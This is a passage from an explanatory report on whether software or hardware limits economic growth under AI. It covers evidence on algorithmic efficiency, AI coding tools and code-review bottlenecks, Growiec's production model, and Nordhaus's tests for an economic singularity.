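| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Known improvements, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
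| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small models, public data | 1.6-fold | 18 months |

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, first author of both Ho et al. papers, gives his best guess that efficiency rises tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because the 2024 paper assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms, which is false and could have badly distorted the result in either direction. The claim that efficiency is rising quickly is much safer than any of these numbers.

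Capability improves more slowly than software efficiency. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a sixfold annual gain in efficiency adds only about 0.3 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 1.05 points higher than GPT-4, a gain that would have taken about three and a half years of software improvement with compute held constant. An increase of 0.3 points corresponds to a roughly threefold increase in the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person.

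### Brittle programs and wasted machines

Programs are becoming more efficient, which might surprise people who use computers every day. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that programs were slowing down faster than machines were speeding up. Around 1970 a text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes of memory. Editors 25 years later took up a hundred times as much, and Wirth did not think their new features justified it.

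In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software becomes more bloated as computers improve and remains brittle, meaning that one small mistake can stop a whole program from working.

Wirth and Lanier could be right even though algorithms have improved. Programmers can use better algorithms and faster machines to add features or finish a program sooner, leaving the user with no gain in speed. Brittleness affects how much useful software people can make more than speed does, because every addition to a large program has to work with everything already in it, and someone has to check that it does.

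### From writing code to reviewing it

AI has made writing code much faster, which makes the importance of checking it easier to see. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for checking before they are added to the product. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

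AI probably wasn't responsible for the whole increase. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%. These estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect, but the methods probably understate a gain that grows with use. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

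Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. This fits Lanier's complaint, although the newer projects also used more modern programming tools.

Reviewing then became the bottleneck. Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a person's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took on more of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed. But that measure misses undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

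It is unclear how far AI can relieve reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews and a survey of developers, 79% of whom used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. The interviews suggested that growing volume pushes developers to adopt AI for reviewing, but the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the volume problem.

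The company is also an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment. Randomised trials would give better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found in an early 2025 trial that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. In a new trial with later tools, so many developers declined to work without AI that METR judged the data unreliable and the measured speedup probably too low.

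### From finished code to users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through to the release of finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

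The effects of coding tools shrink at each step towards a finished product. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic line completion to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, pull requests by about 150%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks at the later steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. In a hypothetical example with this elasticity and equal weights on code and human effort, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

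Counting releases understates the gain if each release now contains more, because a release with fifty new features counts the same as a release with one. The count also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at users too, in four marketplaces for apps and other programs. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps now fails to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them; the data fit either explanation. If discovery is the obstacle, the bottleneck has moved again, from reviewing code to finding users.

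The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much people gain from it. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) accompanies a study of 30 million commits, in which researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

### Software progress and world output

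Measured gains in software efficiency outpace world economic growth. The lowest estimate for AI is 57% a year, nearly twenty times the world economy's 3% growth. Linear programming improved by about 12% a year, four times the economy's rate. But many other algorithms have hardly improved, and part of the gain in AI depends on ever larger training runs. AI may still help to find better algorithms, however.

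The evidence on production is much weaker, because nobody publishes a yearly count of the world's useful software. The closest figure is the 30% rise in releases among developers who adopted every generation of AI tools between 2022 and 2026, or about 7% a year. That is faster than world output grows, but it applies only to those developers, and total use of new apps in the four marketplaces has not increased. The evidence so far does not show that the supply of software people use is growing faster than the economy.

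## Why would software limit growth, and when would hardware take its place?

However quickly the supply of software grows, it raises output only if there are enough muscles and machines to carry out the instructions. Growiec's model expresses this in one equation, where Y is output, X is hardware and S is software:

Y = F(X, S)

F is the function that turns the two inputs into output. Growiec and colleagues leave its exact form open but assume three properties. More of either input raises output, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Output is zero if either input is missing. The two inputs are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one.

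Each input has a human part and a machine part:

X = ζN + K

S = A(hN + ψχK)

| Symbol | Meaning | Can it grow without limit? |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of workers | No, if population levels off |
| ζ (zeta) | Physical work per worker, in units of machine work | No |
| K | Physical capital, meaning all machines, including computers | Yes |
| A | Technological knowledge, the stock of useful instructions | Yes |
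| h | Average skill of a worker | No |
| ψ (psi) | Skill of programs at the tasks that this knowledge covers | No |
| χ (chi) | Programmable share of all machines | No, it cannot exceed 1 |

Hardware is human muscle (ζN) plus machines (K). Software is human thought (hN) plus the work of programs (ψχK), and technological knowledge multiplies both. Compute (χK) appears in both equations because a computer is a physical machine that also runs instructions.

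Only machines (K) and knowledge (A) can grow without limit, so the model's long-run predictions depend on them. Skill has a ceiling because people die and cannot rewire their brains, and a program cannot do better than perform a task perfectly.

### Why the equations have this form

Software is essential because action needs direction. Hardware is essential too, even in an economy that sells mostly advice and entertainment, because all physical action uses energy, as Growiec and colleagues point out. Some essential part of output must therefore always be material, if only to feed people and keep machines running.

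Knowledge multiplies software, not hardware, because a technology is a set of instructions. Growiec and colleagues follow the economist Paul Romer, who pointed out that any number of factories can use the same design at once, but each needs its own machines. If a country doubled its workers and machines, it could double its output with the knowledge it already had. Economists call this constant returns to scale. If knowledge doubled too, output would more than double.

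In Romer's work, people apply the instructions, but here computers can apply them too, so A stands outside the bracket. Growiec and colleagues also include markets, legal systems and culture in A because, in their view, these process information. A therefore covers almost anything that raises output without adding people, skill or machines.

Digital software grows in proportion to compute because programs are almost free to copy. The basic model leaves out patents, licences and other barriers to copying.

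The claim that useful digital software grows in strict proportion to compute is harder to defend than the claim that software is cheap to copy. Once a program has completed all the tax returns, a second copy adds nothing. More compute can also make a single program more capable, but on Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rises only with the logarithm of compute. Doubling compute therefore doubles useful digital software only if there is always more work for the extra copies to do.

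### How the bottleneck moves

In the pre-industrial stage there are no computers, so χ is zero, and K is a fixed amount of land. Growiec and colleagues treat land as small compared with muscle and drop it. Dividing both inputs by the number of workers then gives output per worker:

Y/N ≈ F(ζ, Ah)

Output per worker has a ceiling even if knowledge is infinite, because physical work per worker (ζ) cannot rise. A farmer can dig only so much in a day, however much he knows. Leaving out land is a strange simplification for a farming economy, because it removes the pressure of population on land that Malthus described.

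Engines remove this ceiling by letting K grow. In the industrial stage χ is still zero, so people do all the thinking:

Y = F(ζN + K, AhN)

An excavator, one of the examples in *Industry 4.0?*, replaces the muscle of a man with a shovel and makes its operator's decisions more productive, but it still needs an operator. If a country keeps adding machines without adding knowledge, skill or workers, each new machine adds less to output than the last. Eventually the extra output no longer pays for enough new machines to keep the expansion going. Skill has a limit, so in the long run machines per worker and output per worker can grow only as fast as knowledge. In the model, software therefore limits growth even though firms can build machines quickly.

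If machines do all the physical work, ζ is zero and the industrial equation becomes F(K, AhN), the standard textbook model of capital and labour.

In the digital stage, χ rises above zero and programs begin to add to human thought. Their effect could stay small for a long time. Suppose that programs do 1% as much cognitive work as people, that compute grows by 30% a year, and that knowledge and human work stay constant. After about 17 and a half years, programs do as much as people, and total software has only doubled. After another 17 and a half years, programs do 100 times as much as people, and total software has grown another 50-fold. If programs can replace people in everything, a long period with little effect is weak evidence about what follows. Such a period also makes the theory hard to test early.

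Eventually machines so outnumber people that the human terms hardly matter. Hardware is then roughly K and software roughly AψχK. Both are proportional to K, so constant returns to scale allow it to come outside the function:

Y ≈ K × F(1, Aψχ)

As knowledge grows, the second factor approaches a fixed upper limit. Output then grows as fast as the stock of machines, and more knowledge adds almost nothing.

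Growiec and colleagues call compute the bottleneck at this point, but K in the equation stands for all machines. Once knowledge is plentiful enough, raising the computer share of those machines does not help either, because the economy is short of physical action. Their description is closer to the equation if compute is defined as they define it, to include robots and other devices with digital chips. But a shortage of robots is different from a shortage of data centres, and the equation describes a shortage of robots at least as well.

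The programmable share of machines cannot exceed one, so compute cannot outgrow the total stock forever. The two must eventually grow at the same rate, which depends on how much the economy invests and how much output each machine produces.

### When programs can't do every step

The final stage depends on adding hN and ψχK. This makes programs perfect substitutes for people, so enough compute can replace any amount of human thought. Growiec and colleagues assume this for any single small task but concede that it may not hold for a whole economy, where tasks depend on each other.

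*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task with two essential steps. The steps are complements, but people and machines are substitutes within any step that machines can do. Under partial automation, only people can do the second step, while under full automation, machines can do both.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Output equals 4 / (1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of work done in the first and second steps, so the elasticity of substitution between the steps is 0.5. One unit of human work, split equally between the steps, produces one unit of output. One unit of machine work can replace one unit of human work in any step that machines can do.

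| Units of machine work | Output, partial automation | Workers' share of income | Output, full automation | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 9 | 3.6 | 90% | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 3.96 | 99% | 100 | 1% |

Under partial automation, workers move to the step that machines can't do. Output cannot exceed 4, and their pay rises nearly fourfold. Under full automation, output grows in proportion to the total amount of work, and pay stays at 1 however rich the economy becomes. With one unit of machine work, the two cases look the same, so it is hard to tell early in automation which one an economy is in.

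Growiec gives Instagram and Amazon as examples of full automation. A team of 15 founded Instagram, a photo-sharing service that sold for over a billion dollars in 2012, whereas the photography firm Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak. Amazon, according to Growiec, learned to put a book in a customer's hand without any human input. Neither example is convincing, because Instagram depends on phones that other companies' workers make, and people pack and deliver Amazon's parcels. Both firms automated many steps but not all, which is partial automation by Growiec's own definition.

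The same issue separates Growiec from many economists who study automation. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, reviews the task model, in which capital replaces labour in a widening range of tasks. This lowers costs and raises productivity, but it also takes work away from the people who did those tasks. Growiec and colleagues regard their own equation as a summary of such a model. But Growiec objects that Restrepo's work with the economist Daron Acemoglu assumes that some steps will always need people, and that machines can't immediately do new kinds of work. If AI could learn a new job as soon as someone invented it, new jobs would no longer protect wages.

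To represent partial automation, Growiec replaces the plus sign with a function whose elasticity of substitution is below one. Software can then only approach a fixed multiple of AhN, however much compute the economy adds, so human thought remains the bottleneck. Growiec and colleagues make the same change when they fit the model to United States data, because many tasks could not be fully automated in the years they cover. The version with the plus sign, in which hardware takes over, is therefore a forecast about future technology.

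### Who would earn the income

The model predicts who gains at each stage. Between hardware and software, income moves towards the scarcer input, while within each it moves towards whichever part is growing faster. In his lecture slides, Growiec divides the industrial and digital eras into two phases each:

| Phase | Who loses income share | Who gains it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | People paid for knowledge and skill | Farm labourers and landowners |
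| Early industrial | Physical labourers | Owners of machines |
| Later industrial | Owners of machines | People paid for thinking |
| Early digital | People paid for thinking | Owners of digital software |
| Later digital, under full automation | Owners of digital software | Owners of computers and robots |

Growiec and colleagues find the early industrial pattern in the first decades of the nineteenth century and connect it with Marx's ideas about the exploitation of workers. They date the later industrial pattern from the late nineteenth century. If computers had never arrived, the split between machines and human thought would have stabilized, as in the standard model.

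They place today's rich economies in the early digital phase. Company accounts often don't list the returns to software and data separately, so those returns might appear as the higher profits that several studies have found.

In the last phase, workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their pay doesn't necessarily fall. If people and AI are perfect substitutes in competitive markets, wages stay constant while output grows, as in the example of the two-step task. If they are imperfect substitutes, wages can rise, but more slowly than output. Whether people would still have jobs depends on how willing they are to work at those wages, particularly if they also receive transfers or own some compute.

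The timing of the last two phases is questionable. Growiec and colleagues estimate that software in the United States has grown faster than hardware since 1968. By their model's rule, income should already have been moving from software to hardware since then, but they expect that change in the future.

### How tight the limit is

The equation says that a shortage of hardware would limit output, but not how strictly. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula with a constant elasticity makes the effect easy to calculate:

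Y = (0.44 × X^θ + 0.56 × S^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = 1 − 1/σ

Output, hardware and software all start at 1. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues give hardware a weight of 0.44, which is its share of income at the starting point. They set θ at −0.2, which means an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, and note that the usual estimate for capital and labour is about 0.6.

The table keeps hardware fixed at 1 and increases only software.

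| Software | Output at elasticity 0.83 | Hardware's share of income | Output at elasticity 0.6 | Hardware's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 44% | 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 1.46 | 47% | 1.42 | 56% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 55% | 2.4 | 78% |
| 100 | 7.8 | 66% | 3.1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 76% | 3.4 | 99% |
| No limit | 61 | 100% | 3.4 | 100% |

At an elasticity of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in software multiplies output by 15, and further increases could eventually bring it to 61 times its starting level. At 0.6, the thousandfold increase brings output almost to its ceiling of 3.4 times the starting level. Doubling hardware after the thousandfold increase in software would raise output by 98% at an elasticity of 0.6, compared with 68% at 0.83.

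If software grew by 30% a year, a thousandfold increase would take about 26 years. At the higher elasticity, output would grow by an average of 11% a year over that period with no additional machines, so few people would call the fixed stock of machines a bottleneck in the ordinary sense. At the lower elasticity, output would grow 2.4-fold in the first nine years and then by only about 40% in the remaining 17 or so.

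The evidence for choosing between these elasticities is poor. Growiec and colleagues found no earlier estimates to use, because their division of inputs is new. Instead of estimating 0.83 directly, they picked values that made the model roughly reproduce economic growth, workers' share of income and the extra pay for cognitive work in the United States. The 0.6 comes from many more studies, but it measures how easily capital replaces labour. This is the same as how easily hardware replaces software only if machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking.

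Growiec's work with Jakub Mućk suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States has fallen since the 1980s, but two other teams found that it has risen.

Ordinary growth figures are also unlikely to show which elasticity is right. When software doubles, output rises by 46% at one elasticity and 42% at the other, a difference that errors in measuring software could easily hide. The gap becomes wide only when software has far outgrown hardware, which is the situation the theory is meant to predict. Even rounding the elasticity from 0.833 to 0.83 lowers the ceiling from 61 to 55.

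The elasticity also affects when hardware takes over. A reasonable sign of the change is that more than half of all income goes to hardware, since a smooth formula like this one gives no single date. At an elasticity of 0.83, that happens once software has grown about 3.3 times as much as hardware, and at 0.6, once it has grown about 1.4 times as much.

### Counting faster chips as more hardware

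A faster chip counts as more hardware, as does a lorry that carries a heavier load on the same fuel. Growiec and colleagues argue that physical work varies only in amount, not in quality, and that someone has to build each improved machine before anyone can use it.

If hardware could improve without limit, better machines would help produce more and better machines, and growth would become explosive. Growiec and colleagues rule this out because the laws of physics set a minimum amount of energy for a calculation. They acknowledge that the energy computers need for a calculation has halved about every year and a half for 60 years. But they argue that such gains must end, as gains from running industrial machinery faster largely have, and that physical constraints are already slowing the shrinking of chips.

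This reply works for the very long run but is weaker for the next few decades. As long as chips keep improving, the same spending buys more compute each year, about 70% more if Nordhaus's long-run average is a guide, and it makes little difference whether economists call that better hardware or more hardware. The physical limit also casts doubt on the forecast that output will grow by 20% to 30% a year, because that figure is based on the past growth of compute, much of which came from improvements that Growiec and colleagues expect to end.

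The model also adds all machines together, as if a computer could replace a lorry. If computers multiplied while the number of lorries and cranes stayed the same, K would rise quickly, but the economy could carry no more bricks than before. Growiec and colleagues recognize that programmable devices both perform physical actions and run instructions, and that the available statistics mix the two. But in their basic equation, they count every computer in full as hardware and then count its programs again as software.

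### Energy, materials and data

Growiec and colleagues justify leaving out energy and raw materials by pointing to solar energy, which is so plentiful that it might never run short. But people must build panels, power lines and storage before they can use it. *Industry 4.0?* is more cautious. It lists reliable energy among AI's needs and notes that the environmental damage from fossil fuels limits the available power until clean sources replace them.

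If energy is a third complement, a fixed supply of it would also cap output, however much hardware and software there was. Output would keep pace with machines only if the energy supply did too. A stock of machines that grew by 30% a year would need nearly 14 times as much energy after ten years, unless the machines became more efficient. Raw materials could limit growth in the same way, since a second factory needs its own steel as well as its own machines.

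Growiec and colleagues distinguish instructions from data, such as medical records or driving logs, and leave data out of the equation. They call this a tentative assumption and don't defend it further, though Patel and Han's results count against it. If AI needs new data as well as more chips, digital software no longer grows in proportion to compute. A company could double its data centres and end up with much less than twice as much software, which would delay the point at which hardware becomes the bottleneck.

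## Do national accounts show digital growth turning into output?

National accounts, the official statistics behind GDP, record what an economy spends on machines, programs and workers. If rapid digital growth raises output, the effect should appear in these accounts. Growiec and colleagues attribute more than a quarter of American growth between 1968 and 2019 to digital software. But Nordhaus, also studying the United States, finds that most signs of a coming acceleration in growth are missing.

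### Splitting jobs and equipment

No statistical office divides an economy into hardware and software, so Growiec and colleagues built the series themselves. For labour they used O*NET, a US database of almost 1,000 occupations. They picked seven descriptors of manual work, including manual dexterity, operating vehicles and making repetitive motions. The average importance of the seven gives an occupation's manual share, and the rest counts as cognitive. They then multiplied these shares by the hours Americans worked in each occupation.

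By this measure, cognitive work made up 64% of American labour in 2019, only 6 percentage points more than in 1968. The increase is small partly because Growiec and colleagues measured the content of each occupation at a single date, so the total changes only when labour moves between occupations. A bookkeeper using a paper ledger in 1968 is assigned the same share of cognitive work as one using a spreadsheet in 2019.

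Growiec and colleagues counted buildings entirely as hardware, and intellectual property products, such as computer programs and research, entirely as software. Equipment was harder to classify, so for each of 25 kinds they looked up which occupations use it and gave it the same split between manual and cognitive work as its users' jobs. Equipment used mainly by office workers therefore counts mainly as digital software, even if it contains no program. They call this matching of equipment to its users a tentative assumption and concede that people sometimes do cognitive work with simple tools.

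The resulting estimates of digital software's share of American capital are hard to believe, at 48% in 2019 and 43% in 1968, well before the personal computer. Nordhaus, who also uses data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts computer programs at 1.6% of private fixed assets in 2012, and even all equipment and intellectual property together at only 22%. His total includes housing, which the first study's may not, but "digital software" in that study clearly means something much broader than programs.

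Digital software also grew surprisingly slowly, at 4.8% a year, compared with 2.8% each for physical capital and human cognitive work and 0.8% for physical labour. General-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year for two of those five decades. In Growiec's theory, digital software grows in step with compute, but in this series it grows less than twice as fast as GDP. The proxy for digital software mixes computers with slower-growing equipment, and the accounts weight every asset by its price.

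### What contributed to American growth

Growth accounting multiplies the growth of each input by its share of income. An input that receives a quarter of all income and grows by 4% a year contributes one percentage point to growth. The growth left over after adding up these contributions is the residual, which economists usually treat as a measure of technical progress. Growiec and colleagues instead assumed technical progress of 1.5% a year and included it in both human and digital software.

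They ran a second version to account for changes in the content of jobs. It used a study of West German workplaces by the economist Alexandra Spitz-Oener, which recorded how tasks within the same job titles changed from the 1970s onwards. They applied the German trends to the United States and extended them in straight lines beyond the years of the data.

| Source of growth | Fixed job content: points a year | Share of growth | Changing job content: points a year | Share of growth |
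|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work | 1.13 | 41.7% | 1.14 | 42.4% |
| Digital software | 0.75 | 27.9% | 1.28 | 47.4% |
| Physical capital | 0.64 | 23.7% | 0.34 | 12.4% |
| Physical labour | 0.17 | 6.1% | −0.11 | −4.1% |
| Residual | 0.02 | 0.8% | 0.06 | 2.3% |
| GDP | 2.71 | 100% | 2.71 | 100% |

The contribution of digital software rises from 28% to 47% when job content is allowed to change. If jobs become more cognitive, more of the equipment used in them is classified as digital, so the digital share of capital rises by 34 percentage points over the period instead of 5. Growiec and colleagues regard the version with changing job content as an upper bound on how much jobs changed. In another check, they split equipment using only the most manual and most cognitive jobs. This reduced the estimated stock of digital software but barely affected its growth, except in the version with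 the fewest jobs.

The near-zero residual follows from the method, so it does little to confirm the model. Growiec and colleagues chose the production function's six parameters and the rate of technical progress to roughly reproduce the American record, including GDP growth itself. A progress rate chosen to match GDP growth will leave little of that growth unexplained. The researchers excluded settings that made workers' share of income or the extra pay for cognitive work vary implausibly, but other combinations might fit equally well.

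The assumed progress also affects the ranking of the inputs. Without it, human cognitive work grew by 1.3% a year and digital software by 3.3%. With the same income shares, each contributes about 0.52 points to growth, less than the 0.64 points from physical capital. The assumed progress contributes 0.84 points, nearly a third of all growth. Growiec and colleagues describe the contribution of cognitive work as the accumulation of human capital, but their series consists of hours of cognitive work and the assumed progress, with no measure of schooling.

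In his 2025 lecture slides, Growiec still lists the study as a working paper. It is a useful first attempt to measure new categories, but the 28% figure depends too much on the study's assumptions to serve as an estimate of what computers have added to American output.

### Has software already outgrown hardware?

Growiec and colleagues combine the four inputs and find that software grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%, which they present as a systematic pattern. Most of the gap comes from the assumed progress. Without it, software grew by about 2.0% a year, almost the same as hardware. The version with changing job content gives stronger support for the pattern. In that version, software grew by 3.9% a year and hardware by 0.7%. Without the assumed progress, which is 0.7% a year in this version, software still grew by 3.2%.

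If software really has grown faster for half a century, that weakens the claim that software is the bottleneck, because an input that outgrows its complement becomes relatively less scarce. Software could still be the scarcer of the two if it started far enough behind. The study can't determine whether it did, because both series are indexes set to one in 1968, which show relative growth but not relative scarcity.

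Hardware's share of income would be a better guide. With the elasticity of 0.83 that Growiec and colleagues chose, the growth gap of 1.7 points would have raised that share from about 42% to 46% over the 51 years. With an elasticity of 0.6 and the same weights, it would have risen from about 37% to 51%. Nobody measures the share directly, so a rise of 4 points would be easy to miss, but a rise of 14 points should be visible.

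In their calibration, Growiec and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between the two parts of software, human cognitive work and digital software, at 0.36, which makes them strong complements. Under that assumption, human thought limits the gains from digital software, as the theory of partial automation requires. More digital software should then raise workers' share of income, and they say that it currently does, yet they also list a falling labour share among the main trends since the 1980s. Growing market power or some other force might have outweighed the effect of software, but they don't test for one.

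### Does computing's share rise as its price falls?

Nordhaus starts from observable prices and spending. In his analysis, total growth depends on whether information technology takes a growing or shrinking share of spending as it becomes cheaper.

The Australian economist John Quiggin had described the same two possibilities a decade earlier in a blog post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005). He took Moore's law to mean that computers double in power every two years, or improve about a thousandfold in twenty. One possibility is that computers go on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, so their contribution to growth fades away. The other is that digital methods take over one activity after another, as they had in photography and music, and each then improves as fast as computers do.

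The elasticity of demand for computation, which is the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1%, determines which of the two applies. If it is above one, spending on computation rises as the price falls, and if it is below one, spending falls. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because only an elasticity very close to one would keep growth near its usual 3%.

The table shows how sharply the results for an invented economy depend on the elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else. Computing starts at 2% of spending, and its price halves every two years for twenty years. The last column multiplies computing's share of spending by its logarithmic rate of improvement, which is about 35% a year.

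| Elasticity | Computing's share of spending after 20 years | Contribution to yearly growth at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.02 points |
| 1 | 2% | 0.7 points |
| 1.25 | 10% | 3.6 points |
| 1.5 | 39% | 14 points |

Quiggin thought the elasticity had been slightly above one. Information technology had taken a larger share of investment, but the part of the economy it drove was still small. He also suggested that the elasticity might settle near one, because other problems might eventually become like weather forecasting, where steady improvements in accuracy take exponential increases in computation. He said he still had to work this argument through. His argument resembles the later finding that the capability of AI models rises with the logarithm of compute.

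### Information goods in household spending

Nordhaus runs two tests of whether fast-improving sectors will speed up the whole economy or slow-improving ones will hold it back. The first looks at what people buy, and the second at how firms produce. The first test builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that some services, such as live music, hardly become more productive. As their relative prices rise, they can take a growing share of spending and slow total growth. If people instead shift their spending towards goods that improve quickly, total growth will rise towards the growth rate of those goods.

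The ratio of two goods' spending shares changes at a rate of (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them and h₁ and h₂ are their rates of productivity growth. If σ is 1.25 and computers improve by 10% a year while other goods don't improve, computers' share of spending rises by about 2.5% a year, from 2.0% to 2.6% in a decade. Nordhaus says this is almost exactly what happened after 2000. But over the whole decade, this shift raises total growth only from 1.20% to 1.26% a year.

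He then compared price changes with spending changes across up to 90 categories of American consumption since 1929. Over the full period, goods whose relative prices fell tended to lose spending share, which suggests an elasticity below one. The pattern may have reversed after 1990, but that result could be due to chance. Among information goods that became cheaper, spending shares rose for internet access and computers but fell for video and photographic equipment.

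Shifts in spending patterns slowed growth very slightly. For a group of well-measured goods that made up about a third of GDP, they reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, or by only 0.015 points excluding petrol.

### The simulation of a singularity

The second test concerns production. Nordhaus uses a model with two inputs, labour and information capital:

Y = F(BK, L)

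Y is output, K is information capital, B is how efficient that capital is, and L is labour. If α is capital's share of income, output grows as follows:

growth of Y = α × (growth of B + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

If the elasticity is below one, α shrinks towards zero as information capital becomes more abundant. Output then grows only as fast as labour, however much computing improves. If the elasticity is above one, α rises towards one, and the economy eventually consists almost entirely of information capital that produces more information capital. Each generation of capital is more efficient than the last, so the growth rate keeps rising.

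In his simulation, Nordhaus holds labour constant, sets the elasticity at 1.25 and lets the efficiency of capital rise by 10% a year. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years, although the rate of technical progress stays constant. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but the economy grows faster than that share shrinks, so wages still rise, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year.

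The delay is long because income shares change slowly. In this kind of model, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows at (1 − 1/σ) times the gap between the growth rates of effective capital and labour. If the efficiency of capital rises by 10% a year and its quantity by 3%, the gap is 13 percentage points and the ratio grows by 2.6% a year. Capital's share then rises by about 0.6 percentage points in the first year and takes about 69 years to go from 40% to 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% a year in Nordhaus's simulation.

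In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates when information capital can replace labour, which corresponds most closely to digital software replacing human thought in Growiec's theory. Nordhaus leaves out the separate shortage of physical hardware that would eventually limit growth in Growiec's model. The elasticity of 0.83 between hardware and software doesn't contradict Nordhaus's 1.25, because they describe different pairs of inputs. Nordhaus's figure is better compared with the 0.36 between human and digital software, which would rule out his singularity for as long as it lasted.

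### The six tests

In his 2015 working paper, Nordhaus lists six signs that should appear in production and income data if the United States is on the accelerating path. The first involves multifactor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined.

| Sign of a singularity | What the American data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Multifactor productivity grew by 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and slightly more slowly after 1990 | Negative |
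| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and almost 0.5 points since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Relative to wages, prices fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% of private assets in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
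| Wage growth speeds up | Real pay grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

In a 2021 journal article, Nordhaus extended the trends from the two positive tests to estimate when economic growth might reach 20% a year. Capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity "is not near", but called the conclusion tentative and suggested that others repeat the tests as new data arrive.

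Robin Hanson, from whom Growiec and colleagues borrowed their description of very fast growth, accepted the verdict on this model. In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, he noted that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign, and that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one, which removes the main condition for acceleration. But he also pointed out that other economic models of a singularity are possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

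The two positive results deserve more weight than a simple count gives them. Nordhaus considers them perhaps the most useful tests, because they compare values in current dollars and so depend little on accurate price indexes. The observed rise in capital's share since 2000, 0.47 points a year for the whole economy, is also close to the 0.6 points in the calculation above. An economy in the early decades of Nordhaus's singularity would show a similarly slow rise.

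However, capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to computers. Nordhaus notes that much of the increase may come from housing or measurement errors. And information equipment, unlike intellectual property, fell as a share of private assets after 1990, from 4.5% to 3.7%. If computers were about to take over production, firms would be unlikely to hold a shrinking share of their wealth in them.

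Readers disagreed about what the tests imply for AI. In the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted them as evidence against an early singularity but still thought one had a meaningful probability. The commenter also objected that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on a model with strong assumptions about technical change.

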